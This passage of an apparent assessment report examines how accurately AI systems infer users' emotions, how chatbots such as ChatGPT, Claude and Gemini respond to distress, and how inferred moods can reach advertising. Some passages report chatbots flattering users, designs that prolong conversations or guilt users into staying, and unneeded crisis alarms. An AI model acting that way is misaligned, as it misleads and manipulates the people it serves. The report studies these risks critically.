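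The scoring is strict because there are 28 categories. A model that chooses "nervousness" when the writer ticked "fear" has made both a false alarm and a miss. But the writers labelled what their posts expressed, which may be easier to infer than what they felt. The experiment tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 and 2024.

El-Tawil and colleagues came closer to testing felt emotion by comparing model scores with speakers' own ratings as well as observers' ratings. They trained speech and text models on podcasts labelled by observers, then tested them on the MuSE and IEMOCAP datasets. On the MuSE monologues, the speech model's arousal scores had a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.48 with observers' ratings but only 0.03 with speakers' own. No model that worked on whole monologues exceeded 0.13 for arousal against the speakers'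 ratings. The models predicted valence better. One text model scored 0.64 against observers' ratings and about 0.31 against speakers', while gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI language model not specially trained for the task, reached 0.34 against speakers'.

Valence was much easier to predict when speakers were talking about something personally important. The researchers had gpt-oss-20B rate each sample's significance to the speaker from 1 to 5. For samples rated 5, its valence predictions reached a CCC of 0.8 on MuSE and 0.7 on IEMOCAP. For MuSE samples rated 1 or 2, scores were close to zero. The exact figures need confirmation, because the same model did both tasks and the researchers checked only a tenth of the significance ratings by hand. The pattern is plausible, since someone describing their own unpaid rent gives far more evidence of how they feel than someone discussing rent control.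 A chatbot therefore probably judges valence best in conversations where users have the most at stake.

Weak arousal estimates are a serious problem for labelling stress and excitement, because both are high-arousal states and valence only separates them from each other. A system with decent valence estimates and useless arousal estimates can detect that the tenant feels bad, but not whether they are stressed, sad or exhausted. It can detect that a shopper is pleased, but a shop using it to find excited customers would also pick out contented ones. If a vendor sells a stress or excitement score, the assessor should ask for separate results on arousal, tested against what people reported feeling at the time.

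### Why one tool reports 81%

The Linguistic eXtractor, the market research model described earlier, has a macro F1 of 81% against consumers' self-reports, or about 80% for its 16 emotions alone. That is twice the 40% that five language models scored when labelling social media posts in Li and colleagues' experiment. Most of the difference probably comes from the test, since GPT-4 Turbo was tested in both studies and scored 68% on the consumer survey.

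Ludwig and colleagues made the task easier in several ways. Their survey asked directly about emotions and showed people their own text beside the checklist, which encouraged them to tick what they had just written about. The model answered one yes-or-no question at a time instead of choosing among 28 categories, and it had been trained on other answers to the same survey.

The test sets also seem to have contained equal numbers of texts with and without each emotion. In the survey, 939 people reported joy and 151 reported fear. A fifth of the data went into testing, which would be about 188 joyful texts and 30 fearful ones, but the test sets had 374 and 60 texts, about twice as many. Random guessing scores about 0.5 on a balanced yes-or-no test, so 0.81 is a real achievement, but a smaller one than it seems beside Li and colleagues' 0.40. The test sets for rare emotions were also tiny, with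 15 texts for loneliness and 12 for envy.

Real customers are not evenly split between lonely people and everyone else. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 81% of lonely people and 81% of everyone else. If it were applied to all the survey's respondents, 1.5% of whom reported loneliness, only about 6% of the people it flagged would be lonely.

The version trained further on Amazon and Yelp reviews scored above 95% on other reviews from those sites, but that figure measures agreement with human coders. A vendor could truthfully advertise either 81% or 95% for what looks like the same product.

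### Results from newer models

Newer language models have narrowed the gap in some tests. A 2026 task in SemEval, an annual competition for language software, used US service workers' written answers to the question "How are you feeling?" and their ratings of their own valence and arousal. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the top-ranked entry, which used GPT-5. Its predictions correlated with the self-reports at 0.67 for valence and 0.55 for arousal.

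The arousal result is much better than El-Tawil and colleagues' near-zero scores, but the conditions were easier. The workers were answering a direct question about their feelings, and nearly half of the training entries were lists of feeling words. The score is also an ordinary correlation, which ignores a constant error like the two-point one in the earlier example. Most importantly, the strong result came largely from people whose earlier texts and ratings GPT-5 had been given. In a trial on development data, GPT-5 reached only 0.36. A company could give its model the same help only by regularly asking users to rate their mood.

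Forecasting from text was harder. In a second task, teams predicted how each person's ratings would change by their next entry. A simple formula that used only the person's current rating scored 0.62 for valence and 0.67 for arousal, and adding features of the text lowered both scores. The winning system also did not use the text. The formula probably did well partly because a person at the top of the scale can only stay there or move down. A vendor that claims to predict the next day's mood from a chat should have to show that its system outperforms this formula.

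Conversations with chatbots are more like the products in question. For *AttuneBench* (2026), Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues had 11 people hold 200 conversations with language models on assigned topics, from hobbies to money. Participants could tag any turn with one of 20 emotions. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then predicted the tags. Ten of them had F1 scores between 0.133 and 0.141. Exact matches are hard when the list includes both "jittery" and "nervous" and people can leave a turn untagged, but partial credit for similar emotions raised the scores only to between 0.23 and 0.28. The choice of model explained just 0.3% of the variation in exact-match scores, so switching to a stronger model would have made almost no difference.

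Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a supportive companion with 19 people over 14 days in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*. They had chosen its prompts in trials with Claude Opus 4.8. Over 1,093 sessions, the companion's estimates again matched self-reported valence more closely than arousal. Whether people felt understood had little to do with how inaccurate the estimates were. They felt understood when the companion explored their situation and acknowledged their emotions, so a high satisfaction rating is poor evidence of accurate inference.

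A model's uncertainty is also a poor indicator of whether a message is ambiguous. Inoshita and colleagues sampled 40 answers per text from each of several models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and compared how much the answers varied with how much human annotators had disagreed. The correlations for these two models were only 0.23 and 0.20, while a much smaller model trained on GoEmotions reached 0.47. A model may therefore give the same answer every time to a tenant's message that human readers interpret in three different ways.

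### Typing and mouse movement

Behavioural signals have done better in laboratories than in ordinary life. In a simulated office at ETH Zurich, 90 people worked while software recorded their mouse and keyboard use. The best models in *An interpretable machine learning approach to multimodal stress detection* achieved F1 scores of 0.625 for sorting self-reported stress into three levels, 0.631 for arousal and 0.775 for valence. Mouse and keyboard features were more useful than heart rate variability.

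*One does not fit all* used the same kinds of data, collected from 36 office employees over eight weeks of real work. It measured success with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of two sets of scores. A single model for all employees, tested each time on an employee it had not trained on, reached 0.078. Squaring that figure gives the share of variation the two rankings have in common, 0.6%. Separate models for each employee averaged 0.188 with mouse and keyboard data. Choosing the best combination of algorithm and features raised the average to 0.296, or about 9% of the variation, though picking the best of many attempts tends to overstate accuracy.

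An F1 of 0.625 and a rank correlation of 0.078 are different measures, so they can't be compared directly. Performance is still likely to drop outside the laboratory, because an experiment fixes the tasks and the room, while an employee may type faster because of a deadline, a chat with a friend or a new keyboard. An assessor should also check whether each person's data appeared in both training and testing, since a model tested on people it was trained on can score well just by learning their usual moods.

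Freihaut and Göritz ran the clearest test of that problem, with 179 people and 10,760 hourly measurements. They trained models on the first 80% of each person's data and tested them on the rest. A model given only each person's identity explained 52% of the variation in arousal and 58% in valence. Adding the mouse data lowered those figures to 44% and 47%, probably because the model fitted random noise. Adding mouse data from a standard clicking task also made predictions worse, so differences in what participants were doing at the computer cannot fully explain the result. Most participants reported feeling fairly positive and calm, which left less variation to predict.

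They also reanalysed the data from Banholzer and colleagues' seven-week study of 70 employees, which had found a statistically significant link between stress and the speed and accuracy of mouse movements. The link did not produce reliable predictions on new data. With thousands of measurements, a relationship can be statistically significant and still far too weak to identify a stressed person.

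Research using phone sensors has similar limits. *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* (Dumas, Hokayem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 65 studies that used these sensors to track health. The median study had 52 participants, validation methods varied, and many papers reported little about missing data or how often the sensors took readings. Most studies compared the sensor data with clinical questionnaires, which usually cover symptoms over days or weeks, not passing moods.

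### Is there an outward sign to detect?

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and others raise the more basic objection that emotions have no fixed outward signs. In a 2019 review of research on facial expressions, Barrett and four co-authors concluded that people express anger, fear and sadness very differently depending on culture, situation and individual, and that one expression can accompany several emotions. People scowl when they are concentrating as well as when they are angry, and many angry people do not scowl. If episodes of anger vary this much, more data and better cameras will not reveal a sign common to all of them.

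The objection applies to mouse movements at least as well as to faces. When Freihaut and Göritz allowed the effect of each mouse feature to differ between people, 31 of their 45 models of valence in everyday computer use fitted significantly better, as Barrett's view would predict. But the extra flexibility explained on average less than half a percentage point more of the variation, so patterns specific to each person were hardly easier to find than patterns common to everyone.

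Defenders of text analysis can reply that words can describe a person's situation as well as express a feeling. "Rent is due Friday and I can't sleep" describes an event, a deadline and an effect on the writer, which is the kind of context that Barrett says a face lacks on its own. El-Tawil and colleagues' results for personally significant speech support this reply.

However, models do not always use context well. Inoshita and colleagues found that models agreed best with human annotators on emotions such as gratitude, which people tend to name outright, and worst on ones such as realization, which readers have to infer. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested models on expert-written items, some with obvious emotions and some with hidden ones. On the English items, GPT-5 correctly identified 60% of the obvious emotions and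 32% of the hidden ones. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without explaining why, and the junior asks whether there are any specific suggestions. Most models chose "grievance", while the experts' answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. Another reader might agree with the models, which shows how much the score depends on the experts' judgment.

Even a good reader of context is estimating how people in a given situation usually feel. An eviction notice makes most people desperate, but it could be a relief to someone who wanted to leave and had been afraid to decide. The reply to Barrett is therefore convincing for valence when users describe their own problems at length, but it gives much less support to finer labels and none to a stress score based on mouse movements.

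### Errors by language, culture and group

Lv and colleagues gave the models the same items in Chinese and English. On hidden emotions, GPT-5 scored 57.6% in Chinese and 31.9% in English, and no model exceeded 38.3% in English. The lower score in English is surprising because developers most often test their products in that language. Translation may explain some of the gap, since a polite phrase can hide a different feeling in another language.

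The differences are also large across a wider range of languages. In *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120B, with one prompting method, scored about 42 in Amharic and Algerian Arabic, 53 in English, 76 in Spanish and 84 in Russian. A shortage of training text might explain the low scores in Amharic and Algerian Arabic, but it cannot explain why the model scored so much lower in English than in Russian. Differences in the texts and the annotators probably matter too. A company that tests its detector in one language therefore has little idea how well it works in another.

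Some errors consistently go in one direction. In Inoshita and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B chose disapproval 16 to 27 percentage points more often than human annotators did, and neutral 12 to 14 points less often. Models may be more likely to label ordinary messages as negative when the writer is blunt, as some people are in a second language. Lv and colleagues found a similar tendency in judgements of crisis. Several models rated the risk as elevated when a user complained about stress at work, even though the user was looking forward to a holiday.

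Background affects human readers as well. Li and colleagues' annotators did better with authors who shared their age group, gender and race, a statistically significant difference. Telling the language models the author's demographics helped only slightly, and so small a gain is a weak reason for a company to collect such sensitive information. The researchers also wanted to include non-binary and Hispanic participants but could not recruit enough, so the results do not show how accurate inference is for those groups. Most of the other tests that compared inferences from text with self-reports also used English speakers.

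An overall score can hide differences between languages and groups. If a detector has 60% recall for distress in one group and 20% in another, a product that uses it to withhold advertisements from distressed users protects those in the first group three times as often. The assessor needs precision and recall for each language and group that the product serves, with the number of people used to calculate each figure.

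### Rare states among millions of users

When a state is rare, most of a detector's positive results can be wrong even if its test scores are excellent. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, among people who use ChatGPT in a given week, about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These categories overlap. If the rate for suicidal planning or intent still held among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, it would mean 1.8 million people a week.

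Suppose a state affects 0.15% of a million users, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

- Of the 1,500 people affected, the detector flags 1,350 and misses 150.
- Of the 998,500 others, it wrongly flags 1%, or 9,985.
- Of the 11,335 flags in total, 1,350 are right, or about 12%.

This might be acceptable if a flag only makes the chatbot reply more gently, but it would be a poor basis for calling the police or locking an account. For half the flags to be right at the same sensitivity, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.86%, which would take a very large test set to establish.

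The same arithmetic makes prevalence hard to estimate. The detector flagged 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true rate. An analyst who knows its sensitivity and specificity can correct for this:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.011335 + 0.99 − 1)/0.89, or 0.15%. But if the real specificity were 98.9% and the analyst still assumed 99%, the result would be 0.26%. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially and that small differences in measurement can significantly affect them.

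OpenAI also reports that the clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's replies agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. These rates don't measure accuracy in detecting distress, and they include agreement by chance. If two clinicians each approved 60% of replies, they would agree on 52% of them by chance, and an agreement rate of 74% would amount to a kappa of 0.46.

OpenAI's later update *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports improvements of 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and 52% in cases of harm to others, in tests where the risk emerged across several conversations. These figures again measure safe replies, so a chatbot that treated every user as being at risk could score well. OpenAI did check for such overreaction and found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the added safety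 context. That check is useful, but an auditor would still want the detector's sensitivity and specificity.

### When a weak inference is still worth money

An advertiser can profit from a detector that is too inaccurate for diagnosis, because the advertiser only needs a group that responds better than average. Suppose 20% of users are anxious about money, and a system flags them with 38% precision, the average for language models in Li and colleagues' experiment. Most of the flags would be wrong, but anxious people would make up 38% of the targeted group, nearly double their share of all users.

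Whether that is worth anything depends on how differently anxious people behave. Suppose 3% of anxious people accept a loan offer, compared with 1% of everyone else. Suppose also that each loan earns the lender $50 and that showing the offer costs 80 cents a person.

| 1,000 offers shown to | Anxious people | Loans | Income | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users at random | 200 | 14 | $700 | $800 | $100 loss |
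| Flagged users | 380 | 17.6 | $880 | $800 | $80 profit |

The inference makes a losing campaign profitable even though it is wrong about 620 of the 1,000 people, and the lender does not need to know which ones. If anxious people were no more likely than others to accept, even a perfectly accurate inference would be worthless to the lender.

A similar calculation applies to timing. Suppose a company targets a person during the fifth of their working hours with the highest stress scores, and that both the scores and the person's real stress follow a bell curve. If the company chose hours at random, 20% of them would be among the person's most stressful fifth. With the shared model from *One does not fit all*, this would rise to about 23%, which might not cover the cost of the tracking. With the best personal models it would be about 33%. Two-thirds of the choices would still be wrong, but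 the company would reach people at their most stressed about 1.7 times as often as by chance.

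## Using an inferred state to help

A weak inference can help users, not just advertisers, as long as mistakes do them little harm, as when a chatbot only softens its tone. If the tenant writing at 1:40 a.m. is anxious and the chatbot ignores this, it may reply with nine headings of tenancy law that few people could absorb at that hour.

### What it costs to ignore distress

People sometimes tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell a therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her parents noticed her sleeplessness and anxiety in the autumn of 2024 but attributed them to job hunting. She later died by suicide. Her case shows why a chatbot should not treat such messages like any other request, though one case cannot show that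 a different reply would have prevented her death.

Coldness is a less serious but more common problem. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI in which some people spoke to a version of ChatGPT with a neutral voice and instructions to be more professional. Automated classifiers judged that 12.6% of its messages failed to offer support and 10.7% lacked empathy, compared with 8.3% and 7.6% for a version with a voice and instructions to be emotionally engaging.

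A model can detect distress accurately and still fail to help. In October 2026, Scale AI released DistressBench, a test of leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models were good at spotting distress but often did not refer people to help, according to Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, reports that the models failed in 35% of test conversations and that the problem was worst in conversations with several turns, where they offered sympathy instead of a referral.

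### Ways to respond

The simplest response is to change the tone, and a small change is usually enough. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the open model Llama 3.1 70B to five levels of "relationship-seeking", which includes humour, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest in the user. People found the moderately warm version most engaging and liked the warmest less, and they found the warmer versions no more helpful than the colder ones. A gentler tone may make the tenant more willing to read the reply, but the reply still has to contain good advice.

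Slowing down means giving one step at a time, each of which the person can take now. Quan and colleagues tested a companion for two weeks that chose its approach partly by how strong the emotion was and how much control the person had over the situation. Participants acted on suggestions that fitted their practical constraints. The tenant can't ring the landlord at 1:40 a.m., but could draft a message to send after breakfast.

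A chatbot can also ask whether the person wants comfort, practical help or somebody else to talk to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with a human or an AI. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other, regardless of their choice. After five minutes of texting, only those who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. A chatbot that comforts everyone it labels as sad will therefore disappoint some people who wanted a person.

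The remaining responses are to point the user to human help or to pass the conversation to a more careful model. Both depend on how the company has built the product.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced plans to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The technology news site The Decoder reported that, during testing, the router switched models for individual messages on "sensitive or emotional topics", and that users could tell only if they asked.

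ChatGPT can also carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. A separate model writes short notes, which OpenAI calls safety summaries, about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, which suggests some contain errors.

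OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that can alert someone the user knows. The user nominates an adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case and usually aim to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a brief notice without any of the chat. This review matters because most automated flags for such a rare state can be false. But the user has to set the feature up in advance, and Chatterjee (2026) points out in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that this may be difficult for someone already in crisis.

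Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude.ai that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts, including in fiction. When it detects them, a banner offers helplines from a network covering more than 170 countries. Anthropic's help page also describes a free safety plan. In tests from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 98.7% and 78%. These tests left out the standing instructions Claude receives on the website, so they do not measure the finished product. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude and found that it kept to its crisis advice even when testers pushed back or changed the subject.

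Google trains Gemini to direct people to real-world help when they may be in an acute mental health crisis, according to its *An update on our mental health work*. A one-touch panel lets the user call, text or chat with a crisis worker, and Engadget's *Google updates Gemini's mental health safeguards* reports that this option stays visible for the rest of the conversation. For minors, Google also tries to stop Gemini from acting as a companion or claiming to be human.

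OpenAI treats emotional dependence as a safety risk for adults too. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that the company has trained ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment, with clinicians helping to define what is unhealthy. OpenAI has also added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises* (2025), the company says its 2025 changes cut undesired responses by 65% to 80% in conversations about psychosis, mania, self-harm and emotional reliance. All these test results measure whether a reply was acceptable, not whether the user was better off afterwards.

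### Feeling heard and being better off

People often feel less lonely just after talking to a chatbot. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people rated their loneliness before and after a 15-minute activity.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
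| Chatting with an AI they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The change for YouTube was not statistically significant. The groups were small, but the companion did about as well as a human stranger. Further experiments suggested that the companion helped mainly because people felt heard, meaning they felt it received what they wrote with attention, empathy and respect.

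De Freitas and colleagues then had people talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Among the 314 who finished, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it. Loneliness also fell by about 0.9 points a day over the week, but it fell by about 1.4 points a day in a control group of 362 people who only answered the questionnaire. The study is therefore good evidence that people feel less lonely after each session, but not that this relief accumulates.

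Trials that measured people later have mostly found no lasting benefit. A University of British Columbia team assigned 296 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI called Sam, or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only the students who texted another student were less lonely, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Sam did improve students' mood compared with journaling, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners. The researchers suggest that people also need a chance to care for someone else. They note that students have many chances to meet people, and that an AI companion might help isolated older adults more.

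Kirk and colleagues ran the largest of these trials, in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a model every weekday for four weeks. People were in a slightly better mood after talking to relationship-seeking versions than after talking to colder ones, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank over time. After four weeks, the model's warmth made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy. The personal group ended with slightly worse emotional health than the policy group, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the model only once, so the personal conversations probably did not harm them, though discussing policy may have been a better use of the time.

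Fang and colleagues assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, by text or voice and on different kinds of topic. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Everyone used the chatbot, so holidays or the season could have caused these changes. People who spent longer with it each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more dependent on it, even after adjusting for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to spend, and a bad month could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot.

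There is also evidence that chatbots can help. *CoMPASS* (2026), which presents a test of whether chatbots encourage dependence, cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. Quan and colleagues cite a review of 32 randomised trials that found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety. The long-term effects were not significant, but most of those trials followed people for no more than eight weeks, so they could easily have missed a lasting benefit. A company can reasonably claim that its chatbot comforts people. If it claims that the chatbot reduces loneliness over months, an assessor should ask for a trial of that length with a comparison group without the chatbot.

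### How support goes wrong without an advertiser

False alarms can patronise people. A novelist may get a helpline banner for a scene about suicide, and a tenant who asked about eviction law may get a breathing exercise. Outright refusals seem rare, since Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests in Anthropic's tests. That figure does not count unwanted sympathy, which can also make a person less willing to speak openly. A needless alert to a relative could do more damage than a refusal or unwanted sympathy.

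Crises are easier to miss when the signs emerge gradually. Somebody might mention losing a job on Monday and giving away a pet on Thursday, then ask an apparently ordinary question on Saturday. OpenAI reports that its 2026 update improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Without the starting rate, it is unclear whether safe responses rose from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different numbers of people at risk.

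Flattery is harder to notice because the user enjoys it. A chatbot that detects the tenant's anger might agree that the landlord is being unreasonable and deserves no reply, which would feel supportive but could lead to an eviction. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research that found AI advice more sycophantic than human advice. It also cites a study in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. In another experiment, though, few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

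In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that critics considered too flattering. Lisa Feldman Barrett told Pillay that good relationships challenge people as well as comfort them, and that a good therapist will "hold your feet to the fire". Companies find it hard to do both. Anthropic had its models continue older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 changed course in 10% of them and Haiku 4.5 in 37%, but Anthropic had found that Haiku's disagreement could feel excessive. Some of the conversations may have needed no correction, so Opus did not necessarily fail in the other 90%.

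Most research on emotional support also focuses on comfort. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) examined 60 papers on support systems and found that 57 aimed only to relieve distress, one aimed to build the user's ability to cope, and two aimed to do both. Only three included problem solving. A typical system might calm the tenant every month without helping them to agree a payment plan.

Repeated comfort can also become a habit. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one again, even if they had originally wanted a human. Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day study with OpenAI that matches Fang and colleagues' trial in size and design. Participants' preferences shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

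Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants wanted the AI more over the month while liking it less. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because about a quarter of people would fit this pattern if both ratings changed at random. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. People who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking model had about one extra case for every 11 people, compared with those who discussed policy with a colder model. This is a sign of growing attachment in a general population, but it does not establish that they were addicted.

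Longer-term studies link heavier chatbot use with lower well-being and loneliness, but don't establish that it causes them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavy users reported lower well-being, mostly because they spent less time with people in person. But the study measured time with people and final well-being in the same survey, so low well-being could have led users to see people less. Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn also linked increased chatbot use with loneliness in a year-long study of 2,000 adults, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Folk told 404 Media that the relationship ran in both directions, but warned against calling it a spiral because other changes in people's lives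 could explain it.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks after the study the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

### Why retention can look like support

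Suppose one tenant spends six minutes with the chatbot drafting a message to the landlord, agrees a new payment date and doesn't mention rent again. Another talks to the chatbot for 40 minutes every night, gives each conversation five stars and never contacts the landlord. If the company earns from time spent, the second tenant's conversations will score higher on its usual measures (minutes, active days, ratings and renewals). A team that keeps whichever version scores best will gradually build a product that produces more conversations like these, even if nobody at the company intends it.

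Early ratings are especially misleading. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people initially rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than colder ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. A company that tested both for a day would choose the warmer model and overestimate how much people would like it a month later. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 leading models and found that relationship-seeking behaviour increased between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the neutral setting to the level that produced the most attachment.

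A high return rate does not prove that a product is harmful, either. In the British Columbia trial, the students who texted another student were the most likely to continue afterwards, and they were also the ones whose loneliness had fallen. People may return because something helps them, because they depend on it or because they enjoy it, and usage figures look much the same in each case. To distinguish these reasons, the company would have to ask about life outside the app, such as whether the rent problem is solved and whether the user is seeing friends. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, lists prolonging conversations and making it hard to disengage among the design features associated with emotional harm, but adds that there is still little evidence that these features cause harm across the population.

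### Signs that a use is supportive

An assessor can look for four signs in the product itself, without having to know what its designers intended.

**It serves a goal that the user has or would endorse.** The tenant wants to keep the flat and get some sleep. A company could comfortably tell the tenant that it kept the answer short because they seemed worried, but it would find it much harder to tell them that it kept them talking because they seemed lonely. "Would endorse" matters because people may want flattery at the time and regret it later.

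**The user can decline it.** Trusted Contact meets this test because the user chooses to set it up and can remove the contact at any time. Silent routing does less well because people cannot decline a change they don't know about. Some protections, such as refusing to give instructions for self-harm, should stay on whatever the user prefers, but the company can still explain them.

**It stores no more than it needs.** A chatbot can soften one reply without keeping a record of the tenant's mood. Spotting a risk that builds over several conversations does require a record, but that record should be brief, expire and stay out of other systems. When a companion keeps personal notes to improve its support, users need to be able to see and correct them. Participants in Quan and colleagues' study ran into problems when the companion didn't retain their corrections or repeated old advice.

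**It lets the user leave.** If the tenant writes "thanks, going to bed", the chatbot can say goodnight and stop. It should not ask another question, or try to guilt the tenant into staying as some companion apps do. The tenant should also be able to stop using the chatbot for a month without getting messages that say it misses them.

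## How inferred states reach advertising, pricing and retention

The same message that prompts a gentler reply to the tenant at 1:40 a.m. can also be used to sell things. ChatGPT is the easiest case to follow because OpenAI publishes guides for both the people who see its advertisements and the companies that buy them. OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026, according to its user help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. Adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost plan, may see a labelled advertisement below an answer. The more expensive plans have no advertisements.

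### From a message to a sale

An outsider can observe part of each step between the message and the sale.

| Step | What an outsider can see | What stays inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The kinds of data OpenAI lists, and the user's own settings | Which chats and memories affected a given advertisement |
| Inference | The advertising topics in the user's settings | Scores for intent, sensitivity or likelihood of buying |
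| Category | The advertiser's description of its customers, if it shares this | How the system matches that description to conversations |
| Offer | The advertisement, and a short explanation of why it appeared | The losing bids and the ranking |
| Wording | The version that appeared | Which versions the system favours in which conversations |
| Timing | The moment it appeared | Why the system chose that moment |
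| Price | The price on the seller's website | The seller's pricing rules |
| Result | Totals of views, clicks and sales, which the advertiser receives | Results broken down by the user's situation or mood |

OpenAI's system can always use the current conversation, the user's general location and their language. With personalisation on, it can also use past chats, memories and the user's reactions to earlier advertisements. Even with personalisation off, the tenant's message about rent can influence which advertisement appears beneath the reply, because it is part of the current conversation.

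Some data comes from outside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Creating campaigns for ChatGPT Ads* describes custom audiences, lists of people an advertiser wants to include or exclude. A list for inclusion must match at least 25,000 users. In principle, a lender could supply a list of customers who had recently missed a payment, having inferred their vulnerability before OpenAI received any data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads*, an index of guides for advertisers, also lists a connection to Google Analytics, which records what visitors do on a website. An assessor who reads only the help page for users could miss these routes, because that page describes information that stays within ChatGPT.

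OpenAI discloses that it predicts users' ages from their behaviour to keep advertisements away from minors. The signals include the hours when users are typically active, their habits over time and the subjects they discuss. The same signals could help estimate mood, though OpenAI's guides do not describe this use.

Advertisers describe their customers through "context hints", short phrases about what they sell, whom it helps and when. OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT Ads* suggests that a plumber might run separate advertisements for emergency repairs and routine maintenance. People with a burst pipe are probably stressed, but the plumber only needs to know about the pipe. A lender could write a hint about covering rent before payday, which describes a need and, indirectly, a worried person. The hints inform the match, but OpenAI controls every delivery decision, so neither the plumber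 nor the lender can tell an auditor which conversations their advertisements appeared in.

The system can also choose the wording of an ad. OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* advises companies to supply many versions, each with a different angle, so that the system can find more places to use them. It promises to reach people "at the right moment". A lender might submit "Compare personal loans" and "Rent due before payday?" Reviewers could reasonably approve both, but the second has a very different effect under the tenant's message than under a question about how payday loans work. Someone who checks only the text of ads will miss this problem, because it comes from pairing an ad with a particular message.

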